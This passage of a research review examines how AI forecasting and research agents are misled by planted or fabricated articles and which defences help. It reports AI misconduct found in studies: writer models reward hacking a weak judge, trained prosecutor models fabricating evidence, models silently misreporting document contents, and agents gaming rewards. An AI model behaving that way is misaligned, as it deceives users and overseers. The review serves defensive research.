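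Genuine articles with one altered fact often passed the filter, and they reversed as many opposing forecasts with it as without it. The filter still helps, because altered articles reverse less than half as many forecasts as invented articles do.

### Splitting the archive

Partitioned retrieval divides an archive into parts that share no passages. With eight parts, the system makes eight forecasts, each from one part, and reports the median. A single planted article sits in one part, so it can influence only one forecast.

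Suppose the eight forecasts of a company's insolvency are

0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22

The median of eight numbers is the average of the middle two, here 0.16. If a false report raises the first forecast from 0.10 to 0.95, the median rises only to 0.175, while the mean would rise from 0.16 to 0.27. The table continues the example, replacing the lowest remaining forecast with 0.95 each time:

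| Misled forecasts | Median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

With up to three misled forecasts, both middle numbers are honest. With four, one of them is false, and with five, both are.

When Zhang and Stadie placed a fabricated article in all eight runs, it reversed 82% of opposing forecasts, compared with 14% when only one run could read it. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioned retrieval, because an ordinary search often misses the article anyway. When the systems searched for themselves on ForecastBench questions, partitioned retrieval reduced the reversal rate only from 22% to 14%.

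A deceiver can defeat the median by getting versions of a story into enough parts of the archive. Four articles covering one invented event from different angles raised the reversal rate from 15% to 38%. An eight-run system with an undivided archive did no worse, with a reversal rate of 33%.

True news that appears in only one article gets outvoted in the same way. The defence cut the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. It also changed 21% of clean decisions, whereas 9% changed between the two times Zhang and Stadie ran the undivided eight-run system.

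The defence's effect on accuracy depends on the forecaster. Lu and Zhang tried a similar method with a small model, taking the median of one forecast from each article and one made without any articles. Without fabricated articles, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because the model could no longer raise its probability as it read more articles. With the defence, one fabricated article moved the average forecast by only 0.03. Five fabricated articles accounted for most of the seven or so forecasts used to calculate the median, and 52% of eligible forecasts crossed to Yes, down from 74% without the defence.

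### What the guarantees cover

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the system from which the principle behind partitioned retrieval comes. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved passages.) Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, and a planted one names Mount Fuji. One version of RobustRAG answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword. The planted passage can add at most one to the count for "Fuji", whatever it contains. The system then writes its final answer from the frequent keywords, without returning to the passages.

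For some questions, RobustRAG makes it possible to prove that the answer will stay correct whatever a deceiver writes in a fixed number of passages, even if the deceiver knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, Xiang and colleagues could prove this for 38% of questions. With no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten.

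The guarantee can hold only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. That is a safe assumption for questions about a widely covered topic like Mount Everest, but not for questions about an obscure company with two relevant articles.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) say in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords also discards information, which makes long answers worse. Their system answers the question from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, on the theory that deceivers find it harder to reach the top of the search results than the lower ranks.

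Shen and colleagues prove that this usually works if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction check is accurate enough. The chance that a malicious document enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the accuracy condition is demanding. With m genuine documents, the chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below

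μ / m, where μ is less than ½

With 20 documents, 16 of them genuine, that means an error rate of about 3% at most. The model that Shen and colleagues use for the check is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures also count other kinds of error, but they make it doubtful that the condition holds in practice. The condition would be harder to meet in forecasting, because honest articles about the same company often support different forecasts.

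Later work still assumes that deceivers are a minority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from small samples of the retrieved texts, and its standard test has one false text in eight. Luo and colleagues add that guarantees like RobustRAG's cover only a single round of retrieval, not research in which one round shapes the next.

### Filtering and partitioned retrieval together

The filter catches most invented articles however many there are, and partitioned retrieval limits the effect of a single altered one. Zhang and Stadie therefore ran the filter inside each of the eight parts:

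| Planted material | Reversal, partitioned retrieval alone | Reversal, both defences |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15% | 11% |
| Four invented articles, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| One altered genuine article | 12% | 6% |
| Four versions of an altered article | 17% | 7% |
| Eight versions | 18% | 14% |
| Sixteen versions | 26% | 18% |

When the undefended eight-run system runs twice, about 9% of opposing forecasts reverse by chance, so the combination stopped up to four articles of either kind. Zhang and Stadie count sixteen versions as defeating it, by a rule they fixed before the test. The evidence for that is thin because the test had only 42 questions and the gap between 18% and the 9% chance rate could itself be chance, although the sixteen versions changed more decisions than a simple re-run.

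With no deception, the two defences together changed 29% of decisions, compared with 25% for partitioned retrieval alone. They discarded 39% of the genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. An investment fund could easily pay for 48 calls, but it might object to getting so few forecasts it can act on.

### Why it helps to own the archive

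Only someone who controls an archive can split it. A system that searches the open web gets a ranked list from a search company for each query, so even if it runs eight agents, they can all find the same article. Of the defences that Zhang and Stadie tested, such a system can use only the filter. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system both search the open web, and their published designs do not describe any defence at the retrieval step.

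An archive's owner can also record when each page arrived and which feed supplied it, and can delete a discredited article before the next forecast. A system on the open web often has to rely on the date and author given on the page. It also depends on search and crawling services that could replace content. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, and none of them examined that risk.

One possible substitute is to assign different publishers to different agents, so that each website reaches at most one agent. Zhang and Stadie list this kind of isolation among the controls they did not test. A deceiver with several websites could still reach several agents. One advantage of the open web over a small archive is that an agent can look for a denial from the company concerned.

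### Publisher lists and provenance

An allow-list admits only articles from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent publishers of the 10,600 in their archive. Fabricated articles from obscure websites then had no effect on the average forecast, and the clean Brier score barely changed, at 0.248 compared with 0.250.

That result does not show that allow-lists generally preserve accuracy. The forecaster was more accurate with no news at all, so removing some of its news was unlikely to hurt its accuracy. A forecaster that makes good use of local papers and specialist websites might lose more accuracy if an allow-list excluded them.

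The list of approved publishers failed when Lu and Zhang put those publishers' names on the same fabricated articles. Of the eligible forecasts, 77% crossed to Yes, about the same share as with no list. In a collection of crawled pages, the publisher's name may just be text supplied by whoever made the page.

Verifiable provenance would close that gap. A publisher could sign its articles cryptographically, or the system could confirm that a page came from the publisher's own website. Either method would establish who published an article, but not whether it is true. The false bid for Avon really was in the regulator's database, and the false Walmart announcement came from a genuine distribution service. Provenance checks would not have revealed Monsanto's role in the Roundup review either, because the journal and the named authors were real.

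Comments that a deceiver posts on a trusted website would pass too. Excluding every site with user comments would stop this, but as Luo and colleagues note, it would also remove many genuine first-hand accounts.

Knowing where a source came from may be more useful for working out its author's motives than for deciding whether to admit it, because an allow-list treats everything from an approved publisher the same way, including what the publisher says about itself.

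### Detecting machine-written text

Language models tend to choose predictable words, so a detector can look for text that is unusually easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next word. Lu and Zhang's fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A cutoff that removed 5% of genuine articles removed every fabricated one.

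The filter stopped working well after Lu and Zhang made the generated wording slightly less predictable. The median rose to 5.8, and the filter caught only 31% of the articles. The rest moved 67% of eligible forecasts to Yes, compared with 75% with no filter. Zhang and Stadie's articles were even harder to detect. Another detector placed about a third of their stock articles outside the normal range for genuine news, but only 4 of the 230 articles written for prediction-market questions.

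Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not separate true articles from false ones, because companies can use language models to draft true announcements and people can write lies without any help, as the KGB did about AIDS.

### Checking claims during research

A research agent can check claims as it works or after it has finished. Zhu and colleagues tested both approaches on the open agent DeerFlow, using the planted documents from MisKnow-Agent. They first added a prompt instructing the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to require a primary source, or independent sources that did not seem to repeat each other, for any claim that affected the conclusion. They then tried a second agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected, qualified or removed the claims that failed the check.

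| Defence | Adoption across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the prompt and the second agent worked best with two of the models. With Intern-S1-Pro, however, adoption was 57% with the prompt, 58% with the second agent and 62% with both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent found the planted documents again and accepted them as support, which would be a serious flaw in checking a report against the same web that its errors came from. But each result is based on 100 tasks, so a difference of four or five points may be noise. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often either defence removed true claims from a clean report.

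Luo and colleagues did measure that kind of cost, in their experiment on product recommendations. They had planted pages promoting an invented standard that favoured one product, and they tested four defences with two models:

| Defence | Recommended the promoted product | Recommended the best product, attacked runs | Recommended the best product, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 73% | 100% |
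| Detecting hidden instructions | 20% | 73% | 100% |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | 9% | 66% | 86% |
| Marking ideas that come from one website | 15% | 78% | 100% |

Detecting instructions had no effect because the planted pages contained no instructions, and it used 69% more text processing per run. Dropping stray searches removed only 39% of the searches for the invented standard, along with 9% of normal ones. A search about a power station's "stability index" looks much like any other search about power stations. The agents also often found the planted pages in their first round, before there were any follow-up searches to drop.

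The verification prompt more than halved the promoted product's share, but it also led to fewer correct recommendations, even in attacked runs. The agent recommended nothing in 12.5% of clean runs, showing some of the same blanket scepticism that other instructions to check evidence have produced. The prompt is therefore worth using only if a wrong recommendation does more harm than no recommendation.

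The last defence marks pages that the agent found by searching for an idea mentioned on only one website, and tells the agent not to let those pages decide the conclusion. It did no harm on clean runs, but it activated in only 21% of attacked runs. When Luo and colleagues put the invented standard on a second website, the defence lowered the promoted product's share only from 19% to 18%.

### Proposals still to be tested

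Zhang and Stadie suggest counting near-copies as one source and requiring several independent sources before an event can move a forecast. This would correct a real error, because copies of a report deserve no more weight than the original. An archive's owner could also store all versions of a story in the same part, where they could reach only one of the eight forecasts. Both defences depend on recognising versions of the same story. Software can match reworded copies fairly easily, but articles that approach an invented event from different angles have less text in common. Two honest reporters at the same press conference may also write almost identical stories. Nobody has measured how much genuine news a rule against near-copies would discard.

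Another proposal is to discount events that only one source reports. The supervisor in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster already flags thin sourcing in some runs, so a rule that acted on those flags would need no extra model calls. It would not help in most attacked runs, where the supervisor did not flag thin sourcing. It would also slow the forecaster's response to a true exclusive, which has only one source at first. The closest test is by Luo and colleagues, who marked ideas that came from only one website. They found no harm from the marking when there was no attack, but the best product in their experiment had support from several pages, so the test could not show what happens when an important truth has only one source.

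Lu and Zhang propose widening uncertainty when sources conflict, instead of settling on a median. The system could give a wider range for a share price, but a yes-or-no probability has no range to widen, and moving it to 0.5 may be a poor answer. On the Tether question, 0.5 would have scored much better than the misled forecast but much worse than the forecast made without the false articles. Returning to the forecast made without the disputed reports seems more sensible. Someone who only wants to make the forecast useless could exploit either rule, perhaps by publishing a single contradictory report.

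Finally, a system could compare its forecasts with market prices and flag large gaps. On Lu and Zhang's questions, market prices were far more accurate than any of their forecasters. After reading fabricated articles, one forecaster gave the football club Nice an 85% chance of winning the French league when the market price implied 1%, a gap this check would have caught. But the same forecaster had already given Nice 25% on genuine news, so a check that also flagged smaller gaps would often raise false alarms when there was no deception.

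A forecaster adds most where no market exists, which leaves no price to compare with its forecast, or where it has found something traders missed, in which case a good forecast should differ widely from the market price. Traders may also have read the same false report, as they did with litecoin, so the comparison should use the price from before the report appeared.

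## Can AI systems be trained to weigh a source's motives?

Filters and partitioned retrieval don't change the model itself, so it is still just as likely to accept a false article that gets past them. Training might make it more careful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the trainer intended.

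| What the trainer rewards | What this can teach | A shortcut that also earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | Giving evidence as much weight as its record justifies | Believing nearly all news, because nearly all of it is true |
| Correct reports in a simulated web with planted falsehoods | Looking for the original evidence behind a claim | Recognising how the planted documents are written, or declining to answer |
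| Correct judgements of sources | Asking who made a claim and why | Following a label, or calling every source unreliable |

### Why correct forecasts are a weak lesson

Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 in favour of whatever an article supports. Genuine articles support the right answer 80% of the time. Deceptive ones support it half of the time, because their authors choose a side without knowing the outcome. The forecaster's average Brier scores are

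Genuine articles: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Deceptive articles: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34

Ignoring the article scores 0.25. Trusting it improves that score by 0.09 if the article is genuine and worsens it by 0.09 if the article is deceptive. If fewer than half of articles are deceptive, a forecaster that can't tell which ones are does better by trusting them all than by ignoring them all. If one in 200 is deceptive, its best forecast is 0.7985 instead of 0.80.

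The forecaster could learn more if something set the deceptive articles apart, such as an author with money at stake. But half of these articles are right, and the forecaster then scores better for believing them. In this example, it would take about 45 deceptive questions for the average harm from trust to reach twice its standard error. If one question in 200 is deceptive, the training set would need about 9,000 questions. A set the size of BTF-2, which has 1,417, would contain about seven deceptive ones. The training signal is clearer when deceivers always argue against the truth, as a company hiding its insolvency does, but such cases are rare in ordinary data.

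Training a forecaster to distrust a patient deceiver is harder still. Suppose the newsletter reports accurately for ten weeks and lies in the eleventh. A forecaster that moves from 0.5 to 0.8 on its word improves its score by 0.21 in each accurate week and worsens it by 0.39 in the last, so trusting the newsletter throughout improves the total score by 1.71. The trainer could give more weight to questions on which an error does more harm. Trusting the newsletter throughout would then worsen the total score if the final question counted more than about 5.4 times as much as each of the others. The newsletter's owner stood to gain 1,000 times as much from the final lie as from an earlier one.

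Search agents also find shortcuts that aren't visible in the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes giving correct answers an extra reward if the reasoning is thorough and its facts rest on connected evidence. This should discourage lucky guesses, but a fabricated article can also supply connected evidence.

### Training with planted falsehoods

The most informative experiment on planted falsehoods is in *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026). Agents answered questions that required linking two or more facts, and they could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times. One passage stated the answer. The researchers added up to eight reworded copies of a bare false claim and counted how often agents that had been right without the copies switched to the false answer.

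| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Switched, one copy | Switched, eight copies | Found the original evidence, eight copies | Declined to answer when the evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |

Rewarding correct answers made the agent somewhat harder to mislead with one copy but easier to mislead with eight. The agent also almost stopped declining to answer, because a wrong guess was not penalized.

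EchoSpec first has the model imitate successful searches by a larger model, which had received hints about which articles to find. Reinforcement learning follows. A correct answer earns 1 point if the agent found the original evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. A wrong answer loses a penalty λ, set at 0.1, and declining to answer earns 0, or 1 if the evidence really is missing. The agent also gets a bonus for finding evidence, whatever it answers. An agent that has found the evidence and thinks its answer has a probability p of being right should therefore answer only if

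p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.1, the agent should answer if it is more than about 9% sure. A trainer who wanted it to be at least 50% sure would set λ at 1.

In training, true and false claims had the same wording except for the answer, and both could appear many times, so the agent couldn't score well by simply trusting or distrusting repeated claims. The imitation and reinforcement learning stages both mattered. Switching was still 47.2% with imitation alone and 69.4% with reinforcement learning alone.

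The gains carried over to two search engines not used in training, where the switching rates were 29.4% and 25.1%. This tested the agent on new search results but not on new kinds of deception, since all the false claims were bare assertions. An agent that learned to look for a supporting passage might still believe a fabricated study or a selective account.

The trained agent kept only some of its trust in honest sources. On seven ordinary sets of questions, 47.1% of its answers were right, up from 41.1% before training. But it declined to answer 27.8% of questions when the evidence was intact, not far below the 37.6% it declined when the evidence was missing. With eight false copies present, it answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly, compared with 5.5% for the untrained agent.

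A simple filter that discards clusters of similar passages is an alternative to training. With eight copies, the untrained agent switched only 22.8% of the time when it used the filter. With three copies, which are harder to spot as a cluster, it switched 41.7% of the time with the filter, compared with 23.9% for EchoSpec. Combining EchoSpec with the filter reduced switching to 12.8% with eight copies.

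*MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more varied training environment built on about 32 million web pages. Papers in it would be retracted or corrected as simulated time passed, and fabricated articles would imitate respected journals. In some articles, only a few paragraphs would be false. This is closer to historical deceptions, but the design has not produced results, so the paper's 20% improvement in robustness is a hypothesis and its training curves are projections.

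An agent could also exploit the proposed reward, which adds points for admitting that a line of search failed, changing strategy and visiting different websites. It could learn to write such admissions without reconsidering anything, and it could earn the points for variety by visiting ten websites run by the same deceiver. Another part of the reward favours finishing in few steps, which discourages the extra search that might expose a lie.

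### Rewarding judgements of sources

A trainer can also tell the model how reliable each source is. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence with labels such as "high trust" and "low trust", then swapped the labels without changing the text. The models could classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient.

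Before training, swapping the sources' trust labels changed 10.5% of the confident verdicts of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, the rate was 15.0%, although the reward did not use the labels. In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could judge those claims correctly from the label alone.

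Su and colleagues count any such change as an error because they think labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it searches further, while the text alone should decide the verdict. That standard is debatable, since an uncheckable report from someone who profits from being believed is weaker evidence than the same report from a disinterested witness. "Insufficient" may therefore be the right verdict for one and not the other. The increase came entirely from verdicts moving to or from "insufficient". Direct switches between "supports" and "refutes", which are much harder to defend, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

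To make verdicts depend less on labels, the researchers trained models on each claim twice, with the original labels and with swapped ones, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. For a four-billion-parameter model, verdict changes caused by the labels fell by 7–35% in four of six settings, and the benefit carried over to a test with all labels removed. The training had no detectable effect on Qwen3-8B.

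A trainer could instead teach a model to weigh motives using the earlier test, which keeps the article the same and changes the author's stake. The trainer would need the correct probability for each version. A simulated world could supply it, because the designer knows how often each kind of author lies. The model would also have to infer the stake from ordinary clues, since web pages don't reliably label it.

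### Estimating an adviser's intentions without training

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tried to make agents more vigilant without retraining them. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, worked on 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, or picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model gave them advice that was either helpful or designed to make them fail.

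The agents could judge the advice when asked, but they often still followed bad advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that malicious advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, and those that helpful advisers recommended at 0.54.

The "vigilance harness" is a program that queries the model three times in separate contexts. In the first, the model extracts the action the adviser recommends. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and in the third, it chooses an action without any advice. The program uses the rating to update λ, here its estimate of the adviser's usefulness, by Bayes' rule. It follows the advice over the model's own choice only if λ exceeds the model's estimated skill at the task.

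The average success rates were roughly as follows:

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Prompt warning that advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The agents succeeded about 71% of the time without an adviser. With the harness, they therefore did about as well as if they had ignored the adviser, and they lost most of the benefit of good advice.

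The arithmetic of the harness explains much of this. If λ starts at 0.5, a first recommendation with a positive rating v raises it to

λ = 0.5 + v²/4

An agent with an estimated skill of 0.7 follows that recommendation over its own choice only if v is above 0.89. Two of the three kinds of task allowed only one decision, so a helpful adviser had no time to earn more trust in them. By the break-even formula used earlier for sceptical forecasters, the harness is better than no defence if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning prompt is better if more than about 46% are.

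### What ordinary post-training teaches

Developers already train models extensively after the initial stage of learning to predict text. Pradhan and Goley tested whether this teaches models to check evidence, using four versions of the open model OLMo 3. The first had learned to imitate example answers, and the second had also learned which of two answers people or models prefer. The last two had gone through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how much more influence the analyst in the group chat had with the better evidence, measured by the source preference index when all the other sources disagreed:

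| Version of OLMo 3 | Sound method over unsuitable method | Valid statistics over impossible ones |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| After preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After reinforcement learning (3.0) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| After further reinforcement learning (3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The final model was much better at telling a sound method from an unsuitable one, but barely better at noticing impossible numbers. The extra influence of a well-presented claim over a bare one also rose from 0.61 to 0.67, so the model relied more on presentation while hardly checking the figures.

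Pradhan and Goley suggest that the model learns to reason from the numbers in a problem without questioning them. They propose training on problems that sometimes have invalid premises. Their results come from one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects.

Distrust can also cause problems if a model doesn't disclose it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models documents containing false or harmful claims, found that more capable models reported the contents less faithfully, often without telling the reader, and traced this to post-training. A research agent asked what a company said about its reserves should report the company's claim accurately and add any doubts of its own separately. If the agent corrects the claim without saying so, the reader can't see that the company made a misleading statement.

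### When sources adapt to the reader

An AI system trained to weigh motives applies rules that worked on past sources, and future sources may adapt to those rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem. One of its examples is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops predicting success.

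In their model, the reader announces a rule, and those it judges then decide whether it is worth changing to satisfy that rule. The reader does best by anticipating their response. Suppose a forecaster scores reports from 0 to 10 on how thoroughly they document their claims. In past data, honest reports score 6 and deceptive ones score 3, so a cutoff of 5 separates them perfectly. But if raising the score costs $1,000 a point and being believed is worth $3,500, deceivers will pay $2,000 to reach 5.

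A cutoff of 7 would have rejected every honest report in the past data, yet it works better once sources respond to it, because deceivers would have to spend $4,000 to meet it, more than they would gain, while honest sources would spend only $1,000. If a language model reduces the cost to $10 a point, a deceiver can reach the top of the scale for $70, and no cutoff works. The reader then needs a signal that remains expensive to fake, such as paying out withdrawals.

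In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show how quickly a source can adapt. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey and rewarded them for raising a juror model's probability of conviction. The juror model did not change during training. When the juror's probability started at 0.1, the smallest prosecutor raised it by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after. Fabricated claims per case rose from about one to more than six.

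Starting with a sceptical juror did not prevent fabrication. Trained prosecutors fabricated evidence in nearly every case against a juror whose belief started at 0.1, compared with 73% of cases against one whose belief started at 0.5. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Making a reader harder to persuade may therefore encourage bigger lies unless the reader can also check them.

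Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, let the deceiver and the reader respond to each other, but the reader adapted only through updated warnings in its prompt, and most of the models they tested remained much less accurate than they were without deception. None of these experiments trained the reader's weights against a deceiver that was learning at the same time. A trainer could alternate between training the reader and training the deceiver, then test the reader on a kind of deception that neither had practised.

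### Training with opposed advocates

Another approach, AI debate, gives one AI system a reason to expose another's deception. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which one wins. Proponents hope that it is easier to point out a flaw in a false argument than to defend the argument, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. Rival sources with checkable evidence can correct each other in a similar way.

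In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. When the writer trained alone, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the writer lost. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

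The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The judge's weights never changed, so the experiment shows how to train more honest advocates but not how to train a more discerning judge.

Evidence on whether judges decide better after hearing both sides is more encouraging for people than for models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer.

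In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but a single adviser did not improve it. With 507 people across five experiments, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is still useful evidence that debate can correct a false belief.

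Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges showed no gain comparable to that of human judges, and adding more AI judges did not significantly help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which debate did best of four supervision methods, though all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

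For a forecaster, one advocate could argue that a company is insolvent and the other that it is sound, each trying to expose the interests behind the other's sources. If the only report of a reserve shortfall came from an anonymous website, the second advocate could point that out. But if the company had published no accounts, the advocate could not prove the report false, and the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give it.
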